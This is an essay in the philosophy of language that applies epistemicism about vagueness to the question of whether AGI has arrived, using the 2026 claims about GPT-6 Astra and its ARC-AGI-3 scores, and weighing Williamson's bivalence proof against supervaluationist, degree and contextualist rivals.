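# Epistemicism about AGI: an exact but unknowable threshold

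## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived, and what makes a word vague

Epistemicism is the theory that vague words, such as "tall" and "bald", have exact boundaries even though they seem not to. Its defenders, the best known of whom is the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that the way people use a word fixes where it stops applying, but that people cannot find out where that is. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, also looks like a vague term. If epistemicists are right about vague terms, then some system is the first AGI, an almost identical system is not AGI, and nobody could know which two systems these are.

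### The claims of 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was more confident about roughly when AGI arrived than about which model was the first. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quoted him as saying that if people ask in a few years when AGI was created, the answer will be about this time, and perhaps this model. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra "the first one". In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman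 About Astra and Alignment*, he said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but he expected to cross it "somewhere in there".

Three days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that he gave no definition. He also had a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). His claim could still be true, but without a definition it is hard to check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models,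 complained within hours of "no evidence and no definitions", in a reply that Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes.

The most prominent evidence was a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that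 OpenAI designed. ARC Prize called the result a step change but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, the foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games, unlike the world outside them, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

In a similar exchange earlier in the year, Chen and colleagues argued in an essay in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay rested on benchmark performance, including success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They objected first that good test results can come from processes with none of the flexibility of general intelligence. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, and can go on to sort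 new photographs, but this is little evidence that they can reason about anything else. Language models often reach the same verdicts as human evaluators on the reliability of news sources, yet they give confident ratings where the humans hold back for lack of evidence. The second objection was that "AGI" had always meant robust competence across many environments, and that Chen and colleagues could declare success only by weakening the word. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other, since the first concerns what the machines can do and the second concerns what a word means.

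In November an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own stronger successors. He replied that a clear line is as hard to draw there as it is for AGI, where one cannot simply say that it did not exist before and now suddenly does. A clip of the answer then spread as an announcement that OpenAI had built AGI, according to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Altman had said definitely that AI had not improved itself without human supervision.

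### What the parties disagree about

Part of the dispute comes from ignorance of what Astra can do, which shrinks as test results come in. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize favors the standard harness, in which it expects a future AGI to solve the games, but even a firm answer about which score measures Astra would cover only one kind of game. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which most naturally reads as a request for more tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's to one of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs, and finds that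 nobody has yet evaluated Astra directly on several proposed dimensions of intelligence.

More results would not settle a dispute caused by ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, as "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI has defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person, and then did the job better and more cheaply, might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail ARC Prize's. Some apparent disagreements about AGI come from such differences in meaning. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models because they could take on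 an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Musser also spoke to Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less than they have. Both men could be right, each in his own sense of the word.

Speakers can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but hardly anybody did so in September. AGI Society found no specific definition in either Brockman's statement or Huang's, although The Next Web thought Brockman was using another of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans".

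This looseness did little harm for a long time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why it does harm now. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas, though people imagine a single point. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, existing systems could each do one narrow thing, such as reading postal codes or spotting credit card fraud. They were so far from AGI under any definition that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one person may use "AGI" to mean something that already exists and another to mean something still far off. Toner adds that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it progressed unevenly,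 far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so it has met some definitions and not others.

Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, has compared the approach to AGI with a drive to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for someone setting out from Chicago, but a few hours from the coast, the driver has to know whether the appointment is in San Francisco or San Jose.

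Toner recommended replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence", for AI far beyond people in most or all ways, because this cloud was still distant enough to point at. A dispute in November 2026 was a small test of her account. On 20 November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with its model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that it was a "rather strange kind of superintelligence" that still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), which printed his reply, noted that neither superintelligence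 nor AGI has a universally agreed threshold. Superintelligence may be as far away as Toner thought, but people already disagree about whether it has arrived, as they do about AGI.

### Vague words and the sorites

Toner's cloud mostly illustrates ambiguity, because it consists of many different definitions. Irving's drive also illustrates what philosophers call vagueness, where the edge of a single meaning is unclear. Even if everybody used "the Bay Area" to mean the same region, it would still be hard to say where on the road the region begins, and whether Santa Cruz is in it.

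The same thing happens with AGI once somebody picks a definition and sticks to it. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, did so in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his assessment of a later model from Anthropic. For his purposes, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. His verdict on the model was "almost", because in many tasks it still fell well behind people in important areas. The definition removes the ambiguity, and Mollick's trials of the model, which included building games for a tiny keyboard and planning a business, removed some of the ignorance. But the definition doesn't specify how much smaller the gaps would have to be for "almost" to become "yes". "Expert", "intellectual task" and "as good as" are themselves vague, and "most" is only as exact as the method for counting tasks, which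 can be counted in many ways.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, in which competent speakers who know all the relevant facts still cannot tell whether the word applies. A man of 178 centimetres may be a borderline case of "tall". Measuring him again would not help, because his height is already known. Asking which meaning of "tall" is intended would not help either, because he is borderline in the ordinary sense. The definition does not explain why speakers cannot tell. There may be nothing to know, or there may be a fact they cannot discover.

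Vague words give rise to an ancient puzzle, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. Picture a line of 501 men, the first of them 2,000 millimetres tall and each of the others one millimetre shorter than the man before, down to the last at 1,500. Write T(n) for "a man of n millimetres is tall". The argument has two premises:

$$T(2000)$$

$$\text{for every } n,\ \text{if } T(n) \text{ then } T(n-1)$$

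The first premise is obvious. The second is hard to reject because a millimetre, which is too small to see, never seems to make the difference between a tall man and one who is not. But applying it 500 times leads from the first man to the last and yields T(1500), that a man of 1.5 metres is tall. Either a premise is false, the reasoning is faulty, or the conclusion is true, and each option is hard to accept.

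Philosophers usually apply the argument to heaps, height and baldness. Applying it to AGI needs only a suitable series of systems and one fixed sense of the word, such as Mollick's. Suppose the series starts with a 2019 language model that can barely tell a coherent story and ends with a system that outperforms every expert at everything people do with computers. Between them are a million other systems, each better than the one before by one small improvement, such as catching one more kind of spreadsheet error. The 2019 model is not AGI, and one such improvement never seems to turn a system that is not AGI into one that is. It follows that the last system is not AGI either, which is absurd.

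"AGI" is vague even if real models do not arrive in a smooth series, because the argument needs only possible systems. Training a single model comes close to supplying actual ones, since it changes the model's internal numbers a little at a time and engineers could stop after any step. Released models can be much further apart. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% where GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8%. A leap of that size could in principle carry the field from a clear "no" to a clear "yes" with nothing borderline in between, which would make the vagueness harmless in practice. The reactions to Astra don't suggest that this happened, though with so many definitions in use it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to vagueness.

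How one responds to the sorites depends a good deal on one's view of bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The principle applies to statements with a settled meaning. Borderline cases threaten it because even when the meaning is settled and the facts are known, people feel no inclination to call the statement true or false. The disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach does not threaten it, because "Astra is AGI" makes no definite statement until the speaker chooses a sense of "AGI".

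Epistemicists hold that even a statement about a borderline case is either true or false (bivalence), and that vagueness is our ignorance of which. On this view, somewhere in the line of men, a tall man stands next to a man who is one millimetre shorter and not tall. Likewise, somewhere in the series of systems, one small improvement produces the first AGI.

Altman's remark in November that one cannot say there was no AGI before and now suddenly there is expresses the ordinary resistance to the idea of an exact threshold. Brockman's "somewhere in there" sounds closer to epistemicism because it places a crossing at an unknown point among three models, but he was speaking of most people's thresholds, and so of many senses of "AGI" at once. Epistemicism has three main rivals. Supervaluationism holds that a borderline statement is neither true nor false because it is true on some acceptable ways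 of making the word precise and false on others. Degree theories hold that such a statement is true to some degree between 0 and 1. Contextualism holds that the boundary moves with the conversation.

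## The argument that AGI has an exact cutoff

Most people find it hard to believe that one small improvement could turn a system that is not AGI into one that is, so epistemicists have to argue for it. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, said they must make it credible that exact cutoffs exist and explain why nobody can find them. He thought that doing both would make epistemicism very competitive, because the alternatives were so cumbersome. The argument that cutoffs exist is based on logic and on what it means to call a statement true.

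Nobody seems to have applied epistemicism to AGI in published work, so the AGI examples here adapt arguments about words such as "thin" and "bald".

The arguments work only if "AGI" has the same meaning throughout. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, describes definitions of AGI as resting on incompatible values and assumptions, and the cutoff could fall in a different place under each definition. This section uses Mollick's definition, which compares a system with human experts on tasks done with a computer.

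### A cutoff somewhere in the series

Take the series of systems from the sorites again and number them from 0, the 2019 language model, to 1,000,001, the system that outperforms every expert. Each system after the first does everything the previous one could do, plus one small thing more. Write A(k) for "system k is AGI", and ¬ for "not". Both ends of the series are clear:

$$\neg A(0) \quad\text{and}\quad A(1{,}000{,}001)$$

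Now go through the systems in order. System 1 either is AGI or is not. If it is, the cutoff lies between systems 0 and 1. If it is not, go on to system 2, which again either is AGI, so that the cutoff lies between systems 1 and 2, or is not. This cannot go on past the end of the series. If there has been no cutoff by system 1,000,000, then that system is not AGI and the next one is. So wherever the search stops, it stops at a cutoff:

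$$\text{for some } k,\ \neg A(k) \text{ and } A(k+1)$$

There is only one such k, because each system in the series is at least as good at everything as the one before, so if one system is AGI, every later one is too. The argument requires only that one of the two answers is right at each step, whether or not anyone can tell which.

If one series of systems improves at programming first and another at legal work, the first AGI in one may be a better programmer than the first AGI in the other. An exact cutoff for "AGI" is therefore more like a border through the whole range of possible systems than a single score, and each series crosses that border at its own point.

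Anyone who denies that AGI has an exact cutoff has to reject a premise of the argument or a rule of logic it uses. The ends of the series are hard to dispute, since someone who counts the first large language models as AGI, as Agüera y Arcas does, could start the series with a pocket calculator. That leaves two rules of classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. The law of excluded middle is the rule that each system either is AGI or is not. Proof by cases is the rule that a conclusion is true if it follows from each of those options.

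Rumfitt (2018), in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, gives up proof by cases for vague statements and draws on quantum logic to solve the sorites. Giving up proof by cases is a serious drawback, because people use it with vague words all the time. A safety team that cannot decide whether a system is AGI may reason that the system needs a security review if it is AGI and also if it is not, so it needs one. This reasoning looks good even if "AGI" is vague.

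The series argument does not establish epistemicism, because supervaluationists can also accept its conclusion. They hold that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Suppose that the acceptable ways of making "AGI" precise place the first AGI anywhere from system 400,001 to system 600,000. "Some system is the first AGI" is then true, because it is true on all of them. But "system 500,000 is the first AGI" is true on one and false on the rest, so it is neither true nor false, and the same holds for every other candidate. On this view there is a cutoff, but no fact about where it is. Epistemicists can rule this out only by showing that each statement of the form "system k is AGI" is either true or false.

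### Williamson's proof of bivalence

Williamson argues that nobody can consistently say of a meaningful statement that it is neither true nor false. Teller, in *Williamson’s Epistemicism and Properties Accounts of Predicates*, sets out the argument step by step from Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994). It depends on two principles about any utterance u that says that P:

- **(T)** u is true if and only if P.
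- **(F)** u is false if and only if not P.

Suppose someone points to a system in the middle of the series and says "this system is AGI". Call that utterance u, and suppose it is a counterexample to bivalence.

1. By supposition, it is not the case that u is either true or false.
2. By (T), u is true if and only if this system is AGI. By (F), u is false if and only if this system is not AGI.
3. Step 2 allows us to replace "u is true" in step 1 with "this system is AGI", and "u is false" with "this system is not AGI". The result is that it is not the case that this system either is AGI or is not AGI.
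4. To deny "either A or B" is to deny both A and B. So this system is not AGI, and it is also not the case that it is not AGI.

In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

$$\neg(\text{True}(u) \lor \text{False}(u)) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg(P \lor \neg P) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P \land \neg\neg P$$

The last line is a contradiction, and Pelletier and Stainton (2003) point out in *On ‘the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd’* that this holds even in intuitionistic logic, which does without excluded middle. Giving up that law is therefore not enough to make the denial of bivalence consistent. An intuitionist could still decline to assert or deny bivalence, since in intuitionistic logic showing that a claim's denial is absurd does not prove the claim.

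A more direct argument, which Rumfitt finds in Aristotle, assumes the law of excluded middle, so the system either is AGI or is not. If it is, then u, which states that it is AGI, is true. If it is not, then u is false. So u is either true or false.

The condition that u says that P excludes utterances that say nothing, such as "this dagger is sharp" when there is no dagger. It also excludes "Astra is AGI" when the speaker has no particular sense of "AGI" in mind, so the sense has to stay fixed.

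Williamson defends (T) and (F) with a sentence about himself, "TW is thin". If an utterance says that he is thin, he only has to be thin for it to be true. Similarly, if somebody says that a system is AGI in Mollick's sense, it seems that the system only has to be AGI in that sense for the statement to be true. Anyone who thinks the statement could fail to be true for any reason other than the system not being AGI should explain how.

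Pelletier and Stainton reply on behalf of people who add a third value, "indeterminate", to true and false. If "this system is AGI" is indeterminate, then it is not true, so somebody who calls it true has said something false:

| "This system is AGI" | "'This system is AGI' is true" | Same value? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| indeterminate | false | no |
| false | false | yes |

So (T) fails in exactly the cases under dispute, and a believer in the third value has no reason to grant step 2.

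They also question step 1. In their version of the argument, denying bivalence means saying that neither a sentence nor its negation is true. But "not" can have a weak sense in which "not P" is true whenever P is false or indeterminate. If "this system is AGI" is indeterminate, then "this system is not AGI" is true in the weak sense. One of the two sentences is therefore always true, even with three truth values, so someone who believes in three values never makes the claim that Williamson refutes.

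Williamson's answer to this second objection is persuasive. The negation of a vague sentence should be vague too, and people hesitate over "this system is not AGI" just as much as over "this system is AGI". But with the weak "not", the negative sentence would be plainly true of every borderline system.

The first objection is harder to dismiss. Pelletier and Stainton conclude that one can deny bivalence coherently, though perhaps only with complicated changes to classical logic and to the principles about truth. If they are right, Williamson has shown that denying bivalence has serious drawbacks, and the question is whether epistemicism has worse ones.

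### Teller's objections

Williamson also argues that classical logic and its account of truth are far better than their rivals in simplicity, power and past success, so we would lose a lot if we stopped applying them to vague language. Teller thinks we would lose almost nothing. In clear cases, we can safely assume that a statement is true or false and use classical logic as before. In borderline cases, epistemicists themselves say that nobody can know which statements are true. A premise that nobody knows to be true gives nobody a reason to believe a conclusion, so classical logic would be of almost no use there anyway.

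The safety team's reasoning is a counterexample to the second half of this reply. The team does not know whether the system is AGI, yet it reaches a useful conclusion by considering both possibilities. People plan this way whenever they are unsure of something. If the reply were right, they would have to check the logic each time a borderline case might be involved, and they could not always tell when to check, because "borderline case" is also vague.

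Epistemicism may have logical problems of its own. Pelletier and Stainton point out that, on Williamson's account, the meanings of vague words might keep shifting slightly as people's use of them changes. A word could then change meaning between a premise and the conclusion, so an argument that looks valid would be fallacious. This seems a minor risk for most arguments about AGI, because a tiny shift would matter only to systems between the old cutoff and the new one. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*, raises a more serious doubt. He describes epistemicism as apparently the simplest and most conservative theory of vagueness, and lists classical logic and the plain principle about truth among the main virtues claimed for it. But he also reports that since 2006 several philosophers have found what look like serious problems in combining that principle with Williamson's explanation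 of our ignorance.

Teller also objects to the proof itself, using supervaluationism to show how bivalence could fail without a contradiction. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true exactly when it is true on every acceptable way of making "AGI" precise. "This system is AGI or it is not" meets that standard, but if the system is borderline, neither half of the sentence does. A supervaluationist will therefore reject (T) as Williamson states it.

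Supervaluationists do accept a weaker rule, which permits inferring "u is true" from P, and P from "u is true", along with a similar rule for falsity. Rebuilding the proof on these rules fails because it requires reasoning that u is true if the system is AGI and false if it is not, so u is true or false. The last step is proof by cases, which supervaluationist logic does not allow here. Williamson accepts this, but answers that truth on every acceptable way of making "AGI" precise is not what people ordinarily mean by "truth", because ordinary truth obeys (T).

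The argument then depends entirely on (T), and Teller argues that Williamson's defence of it is circular. When Williamson asks how "TW is thin" could fail to be true except by his not being thin, he assumes that any meaningful statement that fails to be true is false. That assumption is safe only if "thin" already divides people exactly into those it applies to and everyone else. For AGI, one would have to assume that the word already sorts every possible system into one of two groups, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

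Teller is right that the proof gives a convinced supervaluationist no reason to change her mind, but it does show how strange her position is. She has to say that a borderline system either is AGI or is not, although neither claim is true. People normally treat "it is AGI" and "it is true that it is AGI" as equivalent. That counts in favour of (T), but a supervaluationist may reply that habits formed on clear cases are a poor guide to borderline ones.

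A better response to Teller leaves truth out. In his seminar notes *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) observes that one can argue for ignorance in borderline cases without any principle about true utterances. Adapted to AGI, his argument is that this system either is AGI or is not, and nobody knows which. So either it is AGI and nobody knows that it is, or it is not AGI and nobody knows that it is not. In both cases people are ignorant of something.

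This argument does not use the word "true", so Teller's objections to (T) do not affect it. Dorr concludes that whether utterances are bivalent hardly matters to the question of ignorance, though he allows that someone might resist by denying bivalence for propositions, the things that utterances express. A supervaluationist can say that which fact is unknown depends on how "AGI" is made precise. But she then has to admit that people are ignorant of something, when the attraction of her view was that there is nothing to know in borderline cases.

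### Iacona's alternative

Williamson has claimed that one must give up classical logic, give up the principle about truth, or accept that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. In *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, Iacona tries to show that there is another option.

His example is a cat lying half on a mat and half on the floor. A grandmother in the next room guesses that the cat is on the mat. If the cat were muddy and the mat expensive, she would want to know whether any part of the cat was on it, and her sentence would be true. If she were worried about the cat because the floor was cold, she would want all of it on the mat, and her sentence would be false. The meaning of "on" allows both readings. In the original case she has neither in mind, so what she means does not settle whether her sentence is true.

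Iacona holds that a sentence is true or false only relative to an interpretation, which is a reading specific enough to settle whether the sentence is true. Classical logic, (T) and bivalence hold within each interpretation. In a borderline case, however, the speaker's meaning fits several interpretations, some of which make the sentence true and others false. None of these is the correct interpretation, so there is no fact about which one is correct for people to be ignorant of.

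Mollick's definition also allows more than one reading. A company that wants to replace staff might count tasks by the hours people spend on them, while a researcher might count each kind of task once. A system could then be as good as most experts at "most" tasks on the company's count but not on the researcher's. If somebody calls the system AGI without either count in mind, Iacona would say that the statement is true on one reading and false on the other, and that there is nothing further to discover.

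He can also accept the series argument. Any interpretation that settles whether each of the million systems is AGI must put the cutoff somewhere, so the premise that a small improvement never matters is false on every such interpretation. The premise seems true because speakers normally have no such interpretation in mind.

Rumfitt's analysis of Aristotle's argument gives this approach some support. He finds that even if one grants the logic, the argument shows only that a statement is true or false when it has a determinate sense, meaning that it says one particular thing. His examples of statements without a determinate sense come from set theory, where a sentence can be false in one standard model and true in a larger one, and nothing makes either reading the right one. He treats vagueness differently, blaming proof by cases instead.

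Iacona's view is more moderate than that of Braun and Sider (2007) in *Vague So Untrue*. They also keep classical logic, but hold that only completely precise sentences can be true or false, so almost no English sentence is either. On their account, people can usually ignore the vagueness without harm. Even "the 2019 model is not AGI" would then be, strictly speaking, not true. Iacona can call it true because it is true on every reading that fits what an ordinary speaker means by it.

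Williamson considered a view like Iacona's, on which vague sentences say nothing in borderline cases, but set it aside as "extreme" without arguing against it. Iacona answers that the grandmother says something in one sense, since she has something in mind that others can understand, but she doesn't say anything specific enough to be true or false.

An epistemicist can challenge Iacona to explain what happens when people disagree. Suppose two engineers both adopt Mollick's definition, and one says a borderline system is AGI while the other says it is not. They understand each other and seem to contradict each other, but on Iacona's view neither has said anything that could be true or false. One version of his truth principle, like Williamson's, starts with a condition about what the sentence says. Nothing meets that condition in a borderline case, so the principle remains valid for the engineers'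 statements only because it does not apply to them. His other version does apply, but only relative to whichever reading one picks. Iacona can therefore consistently keep classical logic and a truth principle without epistemicism, but he keeps less of the ordinary idea of truth than Williamson does.

Iacona's borderline cases must also begin somewhere. He treats a speaker's understanding as a set of ways of making her words precise. Early in the series, the systems don't count as AGI under any of these ways. Later systems count as AGI under some but not others. One system must be the first with this mixed result, and speakers have no more idea which one it is than they have of where the epistemicist's cutoff is.

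### Unknowable boundaries in the rival theories

The same difficulty arises for most alternatives to epistemicism. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, rejects the view but thinks this difficulty makes it surprisingly hard to resist. He separates the epistemicists' claim of bivalence from a second claim, which he calls Hidden Boundaries, that vague words have boundaries nobody can know. He argues that people who find epistemicism incredible are usually objecting to the hidden boundaries, and that giving up bivalence does not remove them.

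One alternative to epistemicism holds that some statements are neither true nor false. In the series of systems, "this system is AGI" might be false up to system 400,000, true from system 600,000 on, and neither in between. Nobody could know that the true statements start at system 600,000 rather than 600,001. This theory therefore has two unknowable boundaries, while epistemicism has one.

Degrees of truth also leave an exact cutoff. If the degree to which "AGI" applies rises gradually from 0 to 1, some system is the first to reach exactly 1, and the system before it falls slightly short. Speakers cannot say which system that is. They also cannot say whether "AGI" applies to some system in the middle to degree 0.62 or 0.63, although a theory that gives every system an exact degree implies that there is a right answer.

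Teller makes a related point that counts against supervaluationism, though he directs it at Williamson. He writes that a theory that sorts things into three groups with exact membership removes vagueness just as thoroughly as one that sorts them into two.

Defenders of these theories can answer that the theories' own boundaries are vague too. A supervaluationist may say that it is unclear which ways of making "AGI" precise are acceptable, so there is no exact point at which "this system is AGI" becomes true. But one can run the series argument again with "it is true that system k is AGI" in place of "system k is AGI". This is clearly false for system 0 and clearly true for the last system, so by the same reasoning there is a first system for which it is true. The supervaluationist must then either stop using classical logic when she talks about her own theory or say again that there is a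 first such system but no fact about which one it is. Adding a truth value for cases on the border between "true" and "indeterminate" only postpones the problem, because the new value would have borders of its own. Pelletier and Stainton, who defend theories with extra values against Williamson's proof, grant that any theory with a finite number of values eventually faces this problem.

MacFarlane takes this comparison to be the core of Williamson's book and the reason many philosophers came to take epistemicism seriously. If every theory needs to explain why people cannot know certain boundaries, one might as well keep the simplest logic and use the explanation there. The comparison shows that people who dislike hidden boundaries have no good reason to prefer truth-value gaps or degrees of truth. It does not prove that any hidden boundary exists, and it does not count against a theory without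 such boundaries.

MacFarlane proposes a theory of that kind, in which speakers decide where to draw the line as they need to, and there is no threshold for them to discover. He can still accept excluded middle, and even that "this system is AGI" is either true or false, provided that "true" is as vague as "AGI", which Williamson grants. Speakers who have not decided whether to count a borderline system as AGI have also not decided whether to call that statement true. They can agree that it is true or false without supposing that there is already a fact about which. So even if Williamson's proof succeeds, it does not by itself establish an unknowable cutoff. Epistemicists also have to show that people's existing use of "AGI" already settles which systems it applies to, including those they have not decided about.

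## Why the cutoff would be unknowable

Even if people's use of "AGI" settles exactly where the word starts to apply, it is odd that nobody could find that point, since speakers gave the word its meaning and engineers can test the systems. In *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, Magidor says epistemicists have to explain both why people cannot know whether a borderline statement is true and how this ignorance differs from ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing how Astra would do on a test that nobody has run. Williamson answers both questions by arguing that a vague word could easily have had a slightly different meaning without anyone noticing.

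The examples about AGI are again adaptations, and they keep to Mollick's definition.

### How usage fixes a meaning

The explanation starts from the idea that words get their meaning from how people use them. In *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, a doctoral thesis reviewing three decades of debate about epistemicism, Domosławski (2022) points out that "usage" has to cover more than what people call things. "Water" meant a particular substance long before anyone knew its chemistry, so its meaning depended partly on what was in the rivers. For words like "tall" and "bald", though, plausibly only people's readiness to apply them matters.

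"AGI" in Mollick's sense gets its meaning from the words in his definition, so the cutoff depends on how English speakers use "expert", "most" and "as good as". Courts decide who may testify as an expert, employers decide whom to hire as one, and millions of people use the word in passing. If they all used "expert" slightly more strictly and stopped counting newly qualified accountants, a system would have to match slightly better accountants to be AGI.

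Nobody has a record of every use of "expert", let alone of what each speaker would have said about cases that never came up. People also don't know how these uses combine to fix one meaning. MacFarlane, summarising the epistemicists' view, calls the way meaning depends on use "complex and unsurveyable". But Williamson's explanation does not rest only on missing data, so even a complete record might not reveal the cutoff.

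The explanation also requires that tiny changes in usage produce tiny changes in meaning. This is called semantic plasticity, a term that Yli-Vakkuri credits to the philosopher John Hawthorne. A large enough change in usage clearly changes a word's meaning. If everybody used "tall" only for people over two metres, the word would have a stricter meaning. A large change consists of many tiny ones, so Domosławski finds it natural to suppose that each tiny change shifts the meaning a little.

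That does not follow strictly, because a meaning could stay the same through thousands of small changes and then shift all at once. According to Domosławski, Williamson replies that the places where a meaning stayed fixed in this way would be natural boundaries of a sort, and borderline cases don't seem to contain any. A height of 1,780 millimetres, for example, is no more natural a place to divide people than 1,781. This is less certain for AGI. If many abilities tended to arrive together, there would be a gap between the systems that had them and the systems that did not, and the cutoff might stay in that gap however usage varied. But if each system in a series differed from the one before by only one small improvement, no such place would stand out.

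Words might also keep their original meanings even when usage changes. People once defined the metre by the length of a particular piece of metal, and small changes in how they talked about metres afterwards did not alter that length. Perhaps "AGI" in Mollick's sense has likewise kept the cutoff it had when he defined it. Domosławski answers that this would make no difference, because the explanation requires only that the cutoff could easily have been somewhere else from the start, not that it moves over time. The people who chose the piece of metal could have chosen a slightly longer one, and English speakers could have been using "expert" slightly differently when Mollick wrote.

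Speakers would not have noticed such a difference. They would have said nearly the same things about nearly the same systems and felt just as sure that they understood the word.

### From a movable cutoff to ignorance

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows seven and believes that it is seven, which happens to be true. Looking at a clock is a reasonable way to tell the time, but she does not know that it is seven, because if she had looked ten minutes later, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Williamson concludes that knowledge requires safety from error, which means that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it in a similar case.

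Safety also explains why much ordinary knowledge is inexact. Someone looking at a distant tree can know that it is taller than 2 metres and shorter than 200. If she guesses that it is 15 metres tall and happens to be right, she still does not know it, because she would have made the same guess about a tree of 16 metres. If her judgements of height can easily be out by a metre, she can know that the tree is at least 10 metres tall only if it is at least 11, which leaves a one-metre margin for error.

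Domosławski adds a yardstick to the example. The observer uses it to measure the tree, which turns out to be exactly ten sticks high, so her eyesight no longer matters. But the yardstick maker is careless, and some of the sticks are too long. She could easily have got one of those, measured the same tree just as carefully and concluded that it was nine yards high. So even if her own stick is exactly a yard long, she does not know that the tree is ten yards high.

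A vague word is like one of these yardsticks. Someone can know everything about a system's abilities and still not know whether it is AGI, because the standard set by the word "AGI" could easily have been slightly different. Litland and Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Vagueness & Modality*, apply this to guesses about the cutoff. Suppose someone judges that being bald means having fewer than a certain number of hairs, and she happens to pick the right number. People could easily have used "bald" slightly differently, making another number the right one, while she still made the same judgement in the same words. Her judgement would then have been false. She was right only by luck, so she does not know where the cutoff is.

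This depends on her being unable to detect slight differences in usage. If her guess would have shifted whenever usage shifted the cutoff, she would have been right in all similar cases, and the safety condition would not stop her from knowing. But people's judgements are not that sensitive to what millions of other speakers do.

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, named the condition that Williamson relies on here "metalinguistic safety", although they think his explanation fails. It requires that somebody knows something by accepting a sentence only if that sentence could not easily have expressed a falsehood. This is stricter than the condition in the clock example because it also covers cases where the same words would have expressed a different belief. In the clock example, the belief had the same content in every case and only the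 time varied.

### Changes in the world and changes in meaning

Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* distinguishes two ways a true sentence could have been false. "Jack is bald" would be false if Jack had more hair. It would also be false if Jack's scalp were exactly as it is but people used "bald" in a slightly more demanding way, because the sentence would then mean something different.

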